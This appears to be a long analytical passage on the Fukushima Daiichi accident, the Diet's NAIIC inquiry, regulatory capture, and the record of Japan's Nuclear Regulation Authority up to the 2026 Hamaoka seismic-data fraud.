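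The public interest is easy to define for the earthquake check, because the NSC had written the guide and NISA had told operators to follow it. TEPCO plainly wanted the delay, but it is less clear that it had to do anything to get it, since NISA failed to insist. The lobbying over severe accidents in 2010 fits the stricter standard for capture better, because regulators were moving towards a rule and the operators pressed them to slow down for reasons that NAIIC could identify. But regulators often take more than a year to write a major rule, so some of the delay might have happened anyway.

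The blackout case is weaker evidence of capture than it looks. According to NAIIC, the regulator first decided that operators could ignore a long blackout and then asked them to supply the reasons. This was a disgraceful way to regulate, but the reasons cannot have caused a decision made before the operators wrote them. Earlier lobbying might have caused it, but Carpenter and Moss would want evidence of that.

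The regulator's weak expertise explains some failures that lobbying does not. An agency that cannot judge a tsunami model may well accept the one the industry prefers. NAIIC says that a lack of expertise led to capture, whereas Carpenter and Moss would treat incompetence as a competing explanation. But weak expertise would not explain a failure to record a warning or to notice that a report is years late, because neither task requires engineering knowledge.

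Shared confidence that Japanese plants were safe may explain more, since officials who felt it would have seen little urgency in an overdue report. This resembles what Kwak calls cultural capture. The explanation fits less well with the testimony of the NSC's chairman, Haruki Madarame, who told the Diet in February 2012 that "we wasted our time coming up with excuses" for not meeting improved global standards. Kingston's *Mismanaging Risk* quotes him and blames complacency about risk, a particular failing in a country so prone to earthquakes. But Madarame was speaking after the accident, when the reasons would have looked more like excuses than they had before it.

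NISA also had its own reason to defend its past approvals in court. It would have done so even if no company had asked, because losing would have shown that it had approved an unsafe plant.

In the English version of NAIIC's report, Kurokawa added a much broader explanation, calling the accident "Made in Japan" and blaming habits such as "reflexive obedience" and a reluctance to question authority. That explanation is hard to test and does not fit all the evidence. Takao's group at TEPCO kept pressing for tsunami defenses after Muto decided against them. The Kemeny Commission found a similar complacency among Americans in 1979, and nobody at the NRC could produce notes of the 2001 meeting that let Davis-Besse keep running.

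These explanations call for different remedies. Moving the regulator out of METI would remove one source of pressure, but its staff would still need to learn how to check a tsunami model, and they would be no more willing to admit that a plant they had approved was unsafe.

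## The Fukushima accident and the Japanese parliament's investigation

At 2:46 p.m. on March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. Its three running reactors shut down automatically and the diesel generators started, but about 50 minutes later the tsunami flooded the generators, the seawater pumps and much of the wiring. According to TEPCO's later analysis, fuel damage began in reactor 1 that evening, in reactor 3 on March 13 and in reactor 2 on March 14. Hydrogen explosions wrecked the buildings of reactors 1, 3 and 4. The Diet commission, NAIIC, estimated that the plant released about one-sixth as much radioactive material as Chernobyl. The government ordered 146,520 people to leave their homes.

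### What officials told the public

The first evacuation orders came late and reached few people. Prime Minister Naoto Kan took two hours to declare an emergency after TEPCO reported conditions that required one, and NAIIC found that he had not fully understood that the declaration had to come first. At 9:23 p.m. the government told everyone within 3 kilometers to leave, but only 20 percent of people in the plant's host town knew by then that there had been an accident. Most people within 10 kilometers learned of the accident when their order came at 5:44 the next morning. Nobody told them how serious it was, so many packed for only a few days. The zone soon grew to 20 kilometers, and in the nearest towns more than 70 percent of people moved at least four times. Sixty hospital and nursing-home patients died that month from complications of the evacuation.

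The natural disaster explains some of this, because it damaged the emergency communication systems and left only one of the prefecture's 24 fixed radiation monitors working. It does not explain why people 20 to 30 kilometers from the plant spent at least ten days under orders to stay indoors, short of supplies and information. Chief Cabinet Secretary Yukio Edano, the government's spokesman, repeatedly said that the radiation would have no immediate effect on health. But residents also had to worry about cancer, which takes years to appear, and NAIIC thought his statements gave people a false sense of security.

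Japan had spent 12 billion yen over three decades on SPEEDI, a computer system that forecasts where a radioactive plume will go. Its forecasts require data on how much radioactive material a reactor is releasing, but the system that should have supplied those figures failed. Officials published no results until March 23. By then, about half the people of Namie, a town near the plant, had temporarily moved to places with high radiation.

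Investigators later disagreed about whether the forecasts would have helped. *Lessons From Fukushima* (Lukner and Sakaki, 2013), which compares the four main inquiries into the accident, reports that the government's inquiry and a private one thought forecasts based on weather alone could have guided the evacuation, while NAIIC considered them too inaccurate. A family choosing which road to take mostly needs to know the wind direction, which is a reason to publish the forecasts. But a wind forecast is useful only for the hours when a reactor is leaking, and nobody could predict when those would be.

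NAIIC added that the Nuclear Safety Commission had produced one estimate by working backwards from later radiation measurements, but the public mistakenly thought officials had had it from the start. People were still right to suspect that officials had held back information. Toshiso Kosako, a radiation safety specialist advising the cabinet, wrote in April 2011 that SPEEDI results had been available but officials had neither used them properly nor released them promptly. *20 Millisieverts for Children and Kosako Toshiso’s Resignation* (2012) includes a translation of his statement.

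### The word "meltdown"

For two months TEPCO said only that the reactors had suffered "core damage." Its officials knew by then that the fuel had melted, according to CTV News, and computer simulations also indicated a meltdown. On May 15 the company announced that reactor 1 had melted down by 6:50 a.m. on March 12, as the timeline in Fukushima Medical University's *FUKUSHIMA Lives on the Line* shows.

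In June 2016 three lawyers appointed by TEPCO reported that the company had deliberately avoided the term "core meltdown." During a news conference on March 14, 2011, its president, Masataka Shimizu, had told a vice president who was taking part not to use it, The Japan Times (2016) reported. The lawyers thought it highly likely that the government had put pressure on Shimizu, but they found no proof, and former officials denied it. According to The Japan Times (2016), someone in Kan's government had been unhappy that TEPCO released a photograph of the wrecked reactor 1 building without warning.

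NAIIC had already found better evidence against the regulator, NISA. According to a TEPCO record, the company did not tell the public about rising pressure in reactor 3 on March 14 because NISA had forbidden it to. The prime minister's office had asked only to be told what information TEPCO was releasing.

Nuclear Engineering International reported that TEPCO had a manual that would have let its staff identify a meltdown within three days, even though nobody could see inside the reactors. Until 2016, the company had maintained that it had no criteria for identifying a meltdown. At Three Mile Island, where engineers also could not see inside the reactor at first, they did not find strong evidence of melted fuel until 1985.

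On June 21, 2016, Naomi Hirose, by then TEPCO's president, told reporters, "I would say it was a coverup." In a milder English press release that day, TEPCO (2016) apologized for the previous leadership's lack of transparency and called the episode one of the "shortcomings of the past." Hirose took a 10 percent pay cut for one month.

### The 20-millisievert limit for schools

On April 19, 2011, the education ministry told schools in Fukushima prefecture to restrict outdoor activities wherever radiation in the schoolyard reached 3.8 microsieverts an hour. The ministry derived this figure from a dose of 20 millisieverts a year, 20 times the usual limit for the public.

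Kosako resigned ten days later. He had sided with the government before, testifying against atomic bomb survivors who wanted it to recognize more illnesses. He wrote that schools holding normal classes should keep to about 1 millisievert a year, or 5 in exceptional cases. He thought 10 might be tolerable for a few months, with warnings and special precautions. Very few of Japan's 84,000 radiation workers received 20 millisieverts in a year.

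Edano replied the next day that Kosako had misunderstood, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary* (2011). He explained that a child would receive 20 millisieverts only by spending eight hours a day in the middle of the schoolyard and sixteen in a wooden building, every day of the year. The arithmetic works if the building lets in about 40 percent of the outdoor radiation:

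3.8 × (8 + 16 × 0.4) × 365 ≈ 20,000 microsieverts, or 20 millisieverts.

Edano said real doses would be far lower, partly because radiation inside the schools was about a tenth of the level outside. If a child spent one hour a day in the yard, seven in a classroom and sixteen in a wooden house, the same formula would give about 11 millisieverts a year, nearly four-fifths of it at home. This estimate is too high if radiation was weaker around the house or faded during the year. It was fading, and by April 28 readings at 11 of the 13 schools with restrictions had fallen below 3.8 microsieverts an hour. So Edano was right that 20 millisieverts was a ceiling, but a child could still have received close to the 10 that Kosako would barely tolerate.

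By a common estimate, 20 millisieverts raises a person's chance of dying of cancer by about 0.1 percentage points, and a child's by more. NAIIC complained that the government announced its limit without explaining such risks or how they differ for infants and pregnant women.

By the end of April, 34,000 people had signed a petition for a lower limit. On May 2, about 350 parents and other residents went to Tokyo and put soil from a Fukushima schoolyard in front of officials (Yamamoto, 2011, *Fukushima and Hiroshima*). Within weeks, the education ministry was aiming for 1 millisievert a year or less, giving every school dosimeters and offering money to treat contaminated soil (MEXT, 2011). The change was smaller than it seemed because the new target counted only the dose children received at school. On the assumptions above, with 200 school days, a child at a school at the old limit would have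 received about 1.3 millisieverts there.

### How the Diet commission worked

Kan's cabinet set up its own inquiry in May 2011. The opposition Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) had been in power when Japan built its reactors, and it feared that the inquiry would blame past LDP governments. Other legislators objected that the government would be investigating itself. The opposition parties pushed for a separate commission under the Diet, and the law creating it passed that October. The commission was the first of its kind in Japan's constitutional history, and party rivalry was part of the reason it was independent of the ministries.

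A panel of 30 legislators chose NAIIC's ten members. They included a seismologist, a chemist, a former diplomat, lawyers and a science journalist, with Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a medical doctor, as chairman. Reiko Hachisuka headed the commerce society in Okuma, a town inside the evacuation zone, so her role was similar to Anne Trunk's on the Kemeny Commission. Like that commission, NAIIC had about six months to do its work.

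Several of its practices made its findings easier to believe:

- It could ask the Diet to use its legal powers to obtain documents, and did so when NISA ignored repeated requests about the blackout rule.
- It interviewed 1,167 people for more than 900 hours.
- It opened all 19 of its meetings to the public and broadcast all but the first online in Japanese and English. The total audience was 800,000, or about 44,000 per broadcast.
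- It held three town hall meetings, which more than 400 people attended.
- It sent questionnaires to 21,000 randomly chosen households from the evacuation zones. Of the 10,633 people who replied, 8,073 added comments.

Yotaro Hatamura, who led the cabinet's inquiry, kept its hearings closed because he thought openness would make it harder to learn anything new. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had defended its secret reports in much the same way. NAIIC held most hearings in public but made exceptions for some key witnesses, so it did not entirely reject his argument. Its evidence about the blackout rule came from documents, so public hearings could not have made that evidence less candid.

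### The verdict and the conditions for a new regulator

NAIIC called the accident "manmade." It concluded that the government, the regulators and TEPCO had colluded and had "betrayed the nation's right to be safe from nuclear accidents." It also criticized Kan's office for intervening at the plant when it should have been protecting residents. It wanted the next regulator to be:

- **Independent** of operators, promoters and politicians.
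- **Transparent**, with public minutes of its dealings with all three. The Diet would make the final choice of its commissioners after taking outside advice.
- **Professional**, with staff who met international standards and regular exchanges with foreign regulators.
- **Consolidated**, so that one body handled communication, decisions and control in an emergency.
- **Proactive** in keeping up with new knowledge and technology.

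The commission also recommended that a permanent Diet committee, advised by independent experts, supervise the regulator. A regulator whose commissioners and supervisors come through parliament is not wholly independent of politics. But Japan's regulator had previously been part of a ministry that promoted nuclear power, and legislators from rival parties would at least have had reasons to expose each other's mistakes. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) opened two months after the commission's report, with some of the features it had recommended.

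### The three other inquiries

| Inquiry | Final report | People interviewed | Main weakness | Did the earthquake damage vital equipment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | February 2012 | More than 300 | TEPCO's top executives refused to take part | Unlikely |
| TEPCO | June 2012 | About 600 employees | The company was investigating itself | No |
| Cabinet | July 2012 | Almost 800 | No legal powers | Most likely not |
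| Diet | July 2012 | 1,167 | No entry to the damaged reactors | Possibly, in reactor 1 |

Each inquiry's founders suspected the others of bias. The journalist Yoichi Funabashi, who started the private inquiry, refused donations from anyone directly involved in the accident and did not want to partner with a university because power companies gave universities money.

All the investigators except TEPCO's concluded that the accident had been preventable and blamed both the company and the regulators. They were not fully independent of each other, because the private investigators took much of their technical account from the cabinet's interim report, and Kurokawa had led the private inquiry before moving to the Diet's. Still, the political backers of the Diet and cabinet investigations had opposite interests. The LDP had pressed for the Diet commission, which then judged the system that LDP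 governments had built more harshly than the cabinet's investigators did. The cabinet's investigators hardly discussed the close ties between regulators and utilities, although Kan's party could have used those ties against the LDP.

TEPCO stated in its report that nobody could have anticipated such a large tsunami. The company had hired outside experts to check its work, but their chairman admitted that their role was "comparable to a private tutor," with no authority, and that they had not attended any of the hundreds of hearings. In October 2012, after heavy criticism, TEPCO admitted that the accident had been avoidable. It had worried that new safety measures would make local people doubt the existing plants and would strengthen anti-nuclear movements, according to Yahoo News' *Fukushima operator admits downplaying tsunami risk* (2012). TEPCO stood to gain from looking contrite because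 it wanted permission to restart Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, but the admission also gave its critics evidence against it.

The inquiries disagreed about whether TEPCO had meant to abandon the plant on March 15. Kan believed that he had stopped a complete withdrawal. NAIIC thought this was a misunderstanding, because the evacuation plan kept emergency staff on site and no record showed a decision to pull everyone out. It mostly blamed Shimizu for not making himself clear. The cabinet's investigators could not tell what he had intended. The private investigators doubted TEPCO's denials, partly because Shimizu had telephoned leading politicians in the middle of the night.

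### Whether the earthquake damaged reactor 1

If the tsunami alone disabled the plant, higher seawalls and waterproof generators would do much to protect other plants. If the shaking broke pipes before the water arrived, other old reactors might need expensive reinforcement. TEPCO had an interest in blaming the tsunami, which it could call unforeseeable.

The cabinet's investigators pointed out that the diesel generators started after the earthquake and failed only after the flood. NAIIC replied with several pieces of evidence about reactor 1:

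- A small crack could have leaked without visibly changing the pressure or water level. Over 10 hours it could have lost tens of tons of coolant, enough to damage the core.
- Contract workers saw water leaking on the fourth floor, near the tanks and pipes of an emergency cooling system.
- Operators said that they had turned this system off to check for leaks because pressure was falling quickly. TEPCO said they had done so to keep the reactor from cooling too fast.
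- TEPCO had timed the tsunami's arrival with a gauge 1.5 kilometers offshore, so one generator might have failed before the water reached it.

These were good reasons to keep investigating, but they did not prove that the earthquake had broken anything. NAIIC formally concluded that earthquake damage was possible, but a few paragraphs later it wrote that the earthquake had helped cause the damage to reactor 1.

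Later investigations have mostly disagreed with NAIIC. In October 2014 the NRA attributed the generator's failure to the tsunami and the fourth-floor water to the fuel pool above, and found no sign of a significant leak before the flood. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported in 2015 that it had no indication that the earthquake had damaged the plant's main safety features. The tsunami is now a much more likely explanation than the earthquake, though nobody has been able to examine all the pipes around reactor 1 up close.

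NAIIC had wanted independent commissions to continue work on unresolved issues. The private group reviewed the accident again after ten years. Its members wrote that neither the government's nor the Diet's investigators seemed to be planning a similar review (Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident, 2026).

### The dispute over "Made in Japan"

Kurokawa's English preface blamed Japanese culture, but his Japanese preface did not mention it directly. Gerald Curtis, a Japan specialist at Columbia University, called the cultural explanation "the ultimate cop-out" because it meant nobody had to take responsibility. Tatsujiro Suzuki of the government's Atomic Energy Commission complained that NAIIC was presenting itself differently at home and abroad. Kurokawa told the Associated Press that he had made similar points elsewhere in the Japanese report and wanted to reach a global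 audience.

The preface influenced coverage abroad. Although the report named TEPCO, NISA, the Nuclear Safety Commission and METI as responsible, World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* (2012) wrongly said that the commission had singled out no organization, "but rather Japanese culture itself." A critic in The Hindu noted that the Japanese original attributed the disaster to regulatory capture. Lukner and Sakaki left the preface out of their comparison in *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013) because, they explained in a note, it did not necessarily represent the views of all ten commission members.

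The report's main text meets Curtis's objection better than the preface does. In it, NAIIC traced the root causes to organizations and regulatory systems, not to any individual's competence. It warned that replacing people would not prevent another accident, and that the public would not regain confidence if it saw the disaster as one person's error. NAIIC also visited two other plants on the same coast and thought they had escaped a major accident by luck, because they too had prepared poorly for a tsunami. This supports its view that the causes went beyond individuals.

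But bad institutions do not excuse everyone who works in them. Nitta (2012) admired the parts of the report he had checked and found no cultural determinism in them, but he wished the commission had said more about individuals who could have acted despite the system. Kurokawa said the panel had chosen not to name culprits and that criminal investigators could follow up on the dates and circumstances it had given. This was reasonable because prosecutors have powers to search offices and question officials that NAIIC lacked.

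### What the surveys found

*Public Perceptions of Climate Change and Energy Futures* (Poortinga and Aoyagi, 2013) came closest to measuring trust in the regulator. It compared face-to-face surveys of 959 Japanese people in January 2007 and 1,399 in July 2011. The share who thought current rules were sufficient to control nuclear power fell from 19 to 9 percent.

The fall is too large to be chance, but Fukushima may not explain all of it, because an earthquake also caused a leak of radioactive water at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in July 2007, between the two surveys. Four out of five people had not expressed confidence even in the first survey, so the accident destroyed much less trust than one might infer from the final figure.

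In Britain, the share of people confident that the government adequately regulated nuclear power rose from 32 percent in 2005 to 41 percent in 2010. The question differed from the one asked in Japan and nobody repeated it after the accident, so the results show only that trust was probably lower in Japan before the accident. In August 2011, 31 percent of British respondents were confident that their country could handle a major nuclear accident.

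The other figures below come from *Asahi* newspaper polls reported in *Nuclear Power and Shifts in Japanese Public Opinion* (2012) and from Pew Research Center's *Japanese Wary of Nuclear Energy* (2012).

| View held by Japanese respondents | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce or end nuclear power (*Asahi*) | 28% (2007) | 41% (April 2011) |
| Reduce nuclear power (Pew) | 44% (spring 2011) | 70% (spring 2012) |
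| Disapprove of the government's handling of Fukushima (Pew) | 69% (spring 2011) | 80% (spring 2012) |
| Worry that they or their family were exposed to radiation (Pew) | 59% (spring 2011) | 52% (spring 2012) |
| National government is a good influence (Pew) | 50% (2007) | 12% (spring 2012) |
| Self-Defense Forces are a good influence (Pew) | 67% (2007) | 89% (spring 2012) |

The two pollsters got similar results in the spring of 2011, so opposition to nuclear power probably grew modestly at first and much faster over the following year. By then TEPCO had admitted the meltdowns, parents had fought over the school limit and newspapers had become more critical. The polls do not show how much each of these contributed. Fear of radiation is unlikely to be the main cause, because worry about exposure fell over the same year.

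People still had faith in parts of the state. The Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, had done much of the rescue work, and their reputation improved while the government's collapsed. Pew also found that 88 percent disapproved of how TEPCO had handled the crisis, including even 86 percent of those who did not want less nuclear power.

### Whether the commission changed trust

No survey shows whether NAIIC raised or lowered trust. Poortinga and Aoyagi thought the inquiries had probably reduced trust further, but their Japanese data end a year before NAIIC's report. Pew finished interviewing on April 12, 2012, while NAIIC was still investigating. A later poll could hardly have settled the question, because NISA closed two months after the report and people were then judging a different regulator.

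In *My 'Epilogue' of Mr Uda's Book 'Obligation to Dissent'*, Kurokawa points to the report's reception abroad. He received an award from the American Association for the Advancement of Science and a place on *Foreign Policy* magazine's list of top thinkers, but neither shows what Japanese people believed. The evacuees' replies are better evidence. About half of those contacted returned a long questionnaire, and 431 wrote on the back or attached extra pages. Many of them must have thought the commission might listen, although the angriest people were probably the most likely to write.

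The NAIIC report's effect on other institutions is easier to see. Japanese media reported that prosecutors had waited for it before deciding whether to open a criminal investigation. In December 2012, a member of TEPCO's reform task force said the company accepted NAIIC's findings that it had a poor safety culture and had colluded with regulators.

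## Japan's new regulator and its record since 2012

The NRA opened on September 19, 2012. Its founding Act was published in the official gazette on June 27, so parliament had settled the regulator's basic design before the Diet commission (NAIIC) reported in July. One stated aim of the Act was to stop a single government organization from both promoting and regulating nuclear power.

Under the Act (Nuclear Regulation Authority 2012, English translation), the NRA's chairman and four commissioners "shall exercise their authority independently." The prime minister appoints them for five-year terms with the consent of both houses of the Diet. Apart from automatic grounds such as a prison sentence, the prime minister can dismiss them only for incapacity or misconduct, and both houses must agree. This protects them better than the Kemeny Commission's plan for the United States, which called for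 a single administrator whom the president could remove. The NRA is formally part of the Environment Ministry, and METI has no authority over it.

### What the Diet commission asked for and what it got

| NAIIC's request | What Japan did | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from operators | Commissioners cannot work for nuclear companies | Some NRA staff are on loan from those companies |
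| No return to promoting ministries, without exception | NRA staff cannot transfer to offices that promote nuclear power | The rule does not restrict where staff come from |
| Public minutes of dealings with operators, promoters and politicians | The NRA records and publishes its discussions with operators | Talks with METI officials in 2022 went unrecorded |
| The Diet makes the final choice of commissioners, with outside advice | The prime minister chooses and the Diet consents | The Diet can only accept or reject a name |
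| A permanent Diet committee, advised by independent experts, supervises the regulator | A special committee questions the chairman | No outside body regularly evaluates the NRA |

Katsuta and Suzuki (2017), in *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima*, describe the no-return rule and a second rule that bars anyone who has worked for a nuclear business in the past three years from joining the NRA's staff. The second rule cannot cover everyone. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, an anti-nuclear group, examined government personnel data for *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026) and found that the NRA's licensing departments and regional offices had employees on loan from regulated companies and their subcontractors.

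These employees are not allowed to handle their own company's cases, and CNIC concedes that they are a small share of the NRA's 1,064 staff. They may bring the practical experience that Thomas Pigford thought the American regulator lacked. But someone who will return to a power company has a reason to avoid upsetting the industry, as officials who expected to return to METI once did.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) adopted its transparency policy on the day it opened. Under the policy, reproduced in its *Communication with Stakeholders* (2019), the NRA must as a rule disclose what is said about regulation in its meetings and keep records of discussions with the companies it regulates. Its predecessor, NISA, had kept no record of its instructions on Fukushima Daiichi's tsunami defenses. The NRA streams its reactor reviews live and posts the documents and minutes. Nakagawa counts 141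 press conferences in fiscal year 2013.

The Diet did much less about the recommendations addressed to itself. The Cabinet Office's *FY2019 Summary of Countermeasures* lists these as the first of the seven, on supervising the regulator; the seventh, on using independent investigation committees; and part of the fourth, on monitoring the power companies. The cabinet must report to the Diet every year on what the government has done, and its report for 2019 starts with the second recommendation.

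In 2024 Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who had chaired NAIIC, told a Diet special committee on nuclear power that little had changed in Japan, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body. Satoshi Ishibashi, who had worked with him on the inquiry, complained that the Diet had referred to the inquiry's recommendations only once in two years, for ten seconds. A member from the governing LDP agreed that monitoring the regulator was an important job for the Diet, but also raised the ill effects of excessive regulation.

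NAIIC wanted a Diet committee to guard against regulatory capture, but legislators can also use one to press for approvals. By early 2017 the NRA's chairman had to explain to the special committee why restarts were taking so long, and Katsuta and Suzuki thought this might be indirectly pressuring the NRA. They also pointed out that the NRA's two advisory committees on reactor and fuel safety, one of which included Katsuta, can advise only when the NRA asks them to.

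NAIIC itself could not follow up. Shuya Nomura, one of its members, said they would need legal authority to meet again. He was speaking to the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident, the private group that reviewed the accident ten years later.

The NRA invited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to assess it in January 2016. Philippe Jamet, who led the team, said the inspection rules were so rigid that inspectors could not react immediately, and that inspectors should be able to go anywhere in a plant at any time. A Japanese regulator said that an IAEA mission had raised the same problem in 2007 and that Japan had done nothing (Claims Journal, 2016). This time the NRA's chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, accepted the criticism, and by January 2019 the NRA was testing a new inspection system.

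### New standards for old reactors

Before the accident, licensed reactors did not have to meet standards adopted later. The 2012 reforms introduced backfitting, which requires existing reactors to meet the latest standards. This closed the gap that had let TEPCO leave its earthquake reinforcement unfinished for years.

The new standards took effect in July 2013. They require protection against tsunamis, equipment for dealing with a core melt, and checks for geological faults that have moved in the past 120,000 to 130,000 years. Plants also need a backup control room at least 100 meters from the main building in case of a terrorist attack. By the end of January 2017 ten reactors had passed. The cost of compliance had reached about $33 billion by July 2016, according to an *Asahi* survey that Katsuta and Suzuki cite, and companies had decided to scrap six reactors rather than pay for the work.

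The NRA has also enforced deadlines. In 2020 two reactors at the Sendai plant in southern Japan, the first to restart under the new standards, had to stop because their anti-terrorism facilities were not ready.

The government's 2014 energy plan called the rules "the most stringent standards in the world." Katsuta and Suzuki consider this an overstatement. European plants had installed filtered vents before Japan required them. These vents reduce the radioactive material released when operators relieve pressure in the containment. The backup control rooms and mobile power supplies followed measures the United States had taken after September 11, 2001.

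Tanaka was more careful. When the NRA found in July 2014 that the Sendai reactors met the standards, he told reporters that the agency had checked their compliance and that he would not say they were safe. He was right, because some risk remains at a plant that meets every standard, and the NRA does not review evacuation plans. He also avoided reviving the old safety myth. But his answer left local leaders in a difficult position, because the government justified restarts by pointing to the NRA's approval, while the NRA would not say that approval meant a plant was safe enough.

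### Tsuruga and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

In November 2024 the NRA refused a restart for the first time, because Japan Atomic Power could not rule out an active fault under its Tsuruga 2 reactor on the Sea of Japan coast. Reviewers had noticed in 2020 that the company had rewritten descriptions of rock samples in documents it had submitted earlier.

The refusal showed that an operator could fail a review. It is weaker evidence of how strict the NRA is, because companies had already given up on some of the reactors least likely to pass without waiting for a decision. The case of Monju, a government-backed prototype reactor, is at least as informative. In 2015, after repeated safety failures, the NRA questioned whether Monju's operator should be running it, and at the end of 2016 the government decided to scrap the reactor.

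TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant was a harder test because the government badly wanted it running. In 2017 the NRA judged TEPCO competent to operate the plant and approved two of its reactors. From 2020, security failures came to light. An employee had entered the control room with a colleague's ID card, and intruder-detection equipment had been out of order. In April 2021 the NRA barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which prevented a restart.

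The NRA then reconsidered its 2017 judgment, holding public meetings and inspecting the site in August and September 2023, as the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum reported. It lifted the ban that December. TEPCO restarted a reactor at the plant in 2026, bringing the total restarted in Japan since the accident to 15, according to Nippon.com's *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026).

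A ban of more than two and a half years is good evidence that the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) was willing to hurt a powerful company. But it had vouched for TEPCO's competence three years before the failures emerged. People living nearby also had trouble judging whether TEPCO had fixed the failures, because regulators everywhere keep security details secret. One of the NRA's foreign advisers argued, in comments the agency published, that even limited reports show that somebody is examining security carefully, which "by itself should be reassuring," though this would mainly reassure people who already trusted the NRA.

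### The unrecorded talks and the split vote

The 2012 reforms limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of up to 20 years. In 2022 the government wanted to let them run longer. The NRA told its staff in early October to review the rules, but the staff had been discussing the matter with METI's energy agency since the end of July. The staff had not told the commissioners or kept records, according to RNA News' *Credible nuclear regulation needs independence, transparency*.

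When the talks came to light in December, the staff denied coordinating safety rules with the energy agency. They may have been telling the truth, but without minutes they could not prove it. NAIIC had wanted public minutes of contacts with organizations that promote nuclear power for this reason. The NRA's record-keeping rule mentioned the companies it regulated, which did not include METI, but the Diet had also asked for rules on contacts with organizations that promote nuclear power when it passed the founding Act.

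In February 2023 the commissioners approved the new system by four votes to one. Some of the time a reactor spends shut down, for example during an NRA review, would no longer count toward its 60-year operating limit. A reactor idle for 12 years for such reasons could run until 72 years after it first started. In exchange, the NRA would check the condition of aging reactors after 30 years and at least every 10 years from then on.

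Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist, voted against the change because no new scientific finding had prompted it and he did not think it made reactors safer. Another commissioner voted in favor but complained that an outside deadline had rushed the commissioners. The majority considered how long reactors could operate a matter of energy policy and saw the NRA's job as checking whether each reactor was fit to run. This position is reasonable, since a fixed age limit is a crude measure of wear, but it would have been more convincing if the NRA's staff had not started with private talks at METI.

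### Whether the NRA gained real power

The LDP returned to power in December 2012 and wanted quick restarts, yet only six reactors were running in 2020. In *Nuclear Restart Politics*, Koppenborg (2021) argues that restarts were slow because the "nuclear village" of the LDP, METI and the industry still set policy goals but lost control over carrying them out, due to the NRA and a wave of lawsuits by citizens. Koppenborg also argues, in *Japan's Nuclear Disaster and the Politics of Safety Governance*, that the NRA resisted capture and raised the utilities' safety costs.

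The $33 billion supports Koppenborg, since a captured regulator would hardly have imposed such costs on the industry. The slow pace of restarts is more ambiguous evidence. Katsuta and Suzuki blame it partly on companies that aimed for the bare minimum and had to keep answering the NRA's objections, which suggests that the reviews were serious. But courts also stopped reactors, including two that had restarted by early 2017, and slow reviews aren't necessarily thorough.

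The political pressure has grown since Koppenborg wrote. Ohno (2026), in *Japan Unveils New Energy Policy Package*, reports that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government called in August 2026 for the maximum use of nuclear power, with safety as a prerequisite. More restarts would not show that the NRA had given in, because reactors that meet the standards are supposed to restart. The rule on reactor lifetimes is better evidence for the critics, because the NRA changed its own regulations to fit the government's plans.

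The critics can also point to the staff on loan and the unrecorded talks. These are evidence of the NRA's closeness to the industry and METI, but they do not show that it knowingly approved a reactor that failed its standards. At the Hamaoka plant, the NRA accepted false figures because the operator deceived it.

### The Hamaoka fraud

Hamaoka, Chubu Electric's only nuclear plant, stands on the coast about 200 kilometers west of Tokyo, where seismologists expect a huge earthquake along the Nankai Trough. It has been shut since 2011 at the government's request. Chubu applied for a review of reactor 4 in 2014 and reactor 3 in 2015.

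Much of the review concerned the strongest shaking the plant should be able to withstand. Engineers can simulate the same earthquake many times with slightly different assumptions, each producing a different seismic wave. Chubu told the NRA that it had generated 20 waves and used the one closest to their average. Its employees had actually chosen the wave they wanted first and then picked 19 others that made it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026).

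A small invented example shows why the comparison with the average then proves nothing. Suppose a company runs 15 simulations and describes each wave by its peak shaking in gal:

820, 880, 900, 930, 970, 1,040, 1,080, 1,100, 1,130, 1,170, 1,220, 1,260, 1,290, 1,320, 1,390

The average of all 15 is 1,100. The company has to submit five waves and use the one closest to their average.

| How the company picks the five | Waves it submits | Average | Wave it uses |
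|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 880, 1,040, 1,100, 1,170, 1,290 | 1,096 | 1,100 |
| To justify 900 | 820, 880, 900, 930, 970 | 900 | 900 |
| To justify 1,290 | 1,220, 1,260, 1,290, 1,320, 1,390 | 1,296 | 1,290 |

A reviewer who checks the second row will find that the arithmetic is correct and that 900 is the closest wave to the average. But the company could have justified 1,290 just as easily, so passing the test doesn't show which wave is typical. The company submitted the five weakest of the 15 waves, a selection that had a 1 in 3,003 chance of occurring at random. The trick is obvious to anyone who can see all 15, but a reviewer who sees only those five can't detect it.

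In September 2026 a committee of outside lawyers reported that at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments of ground shaking involved misconduct such as false explanations or concealment. It could not clear the other 17 because too few records survived, Xinhua reported. The falsification had begun by about 2012, before Chubu applied for a review. The NRA had spent nine years on the review and in September 2023 accepted Chubu's ground-shaking figure of 1,200 gal as reasonable.

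Senior managers dismissed concerns that employees raised inside the company in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The fraud came out through a whistleblower's tip. After months of investigation, the NRA suspended the review in December 2025, and Chubu publicly admitted the problem on January 5, 2026.

The NRA's reviewers probably missed the fraud for the same reason as the reviewer in the example. They saw only the waves Chubu gave them, and those passed the test. To catch the fraud, they would have needed to see all of Chubu's simulations, with the date of each run, or to run their own. Broadcasting the meetings could not help, because viewers saw the same selected data as the NRA. At Tsuruga, by contrast, reviewers could compare the altered descriptions with an earlier version. The NRA could make this kind of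 fraud harder by choosing the assumptions for each simulation itself, or by making companies commit to them before seeing any results.

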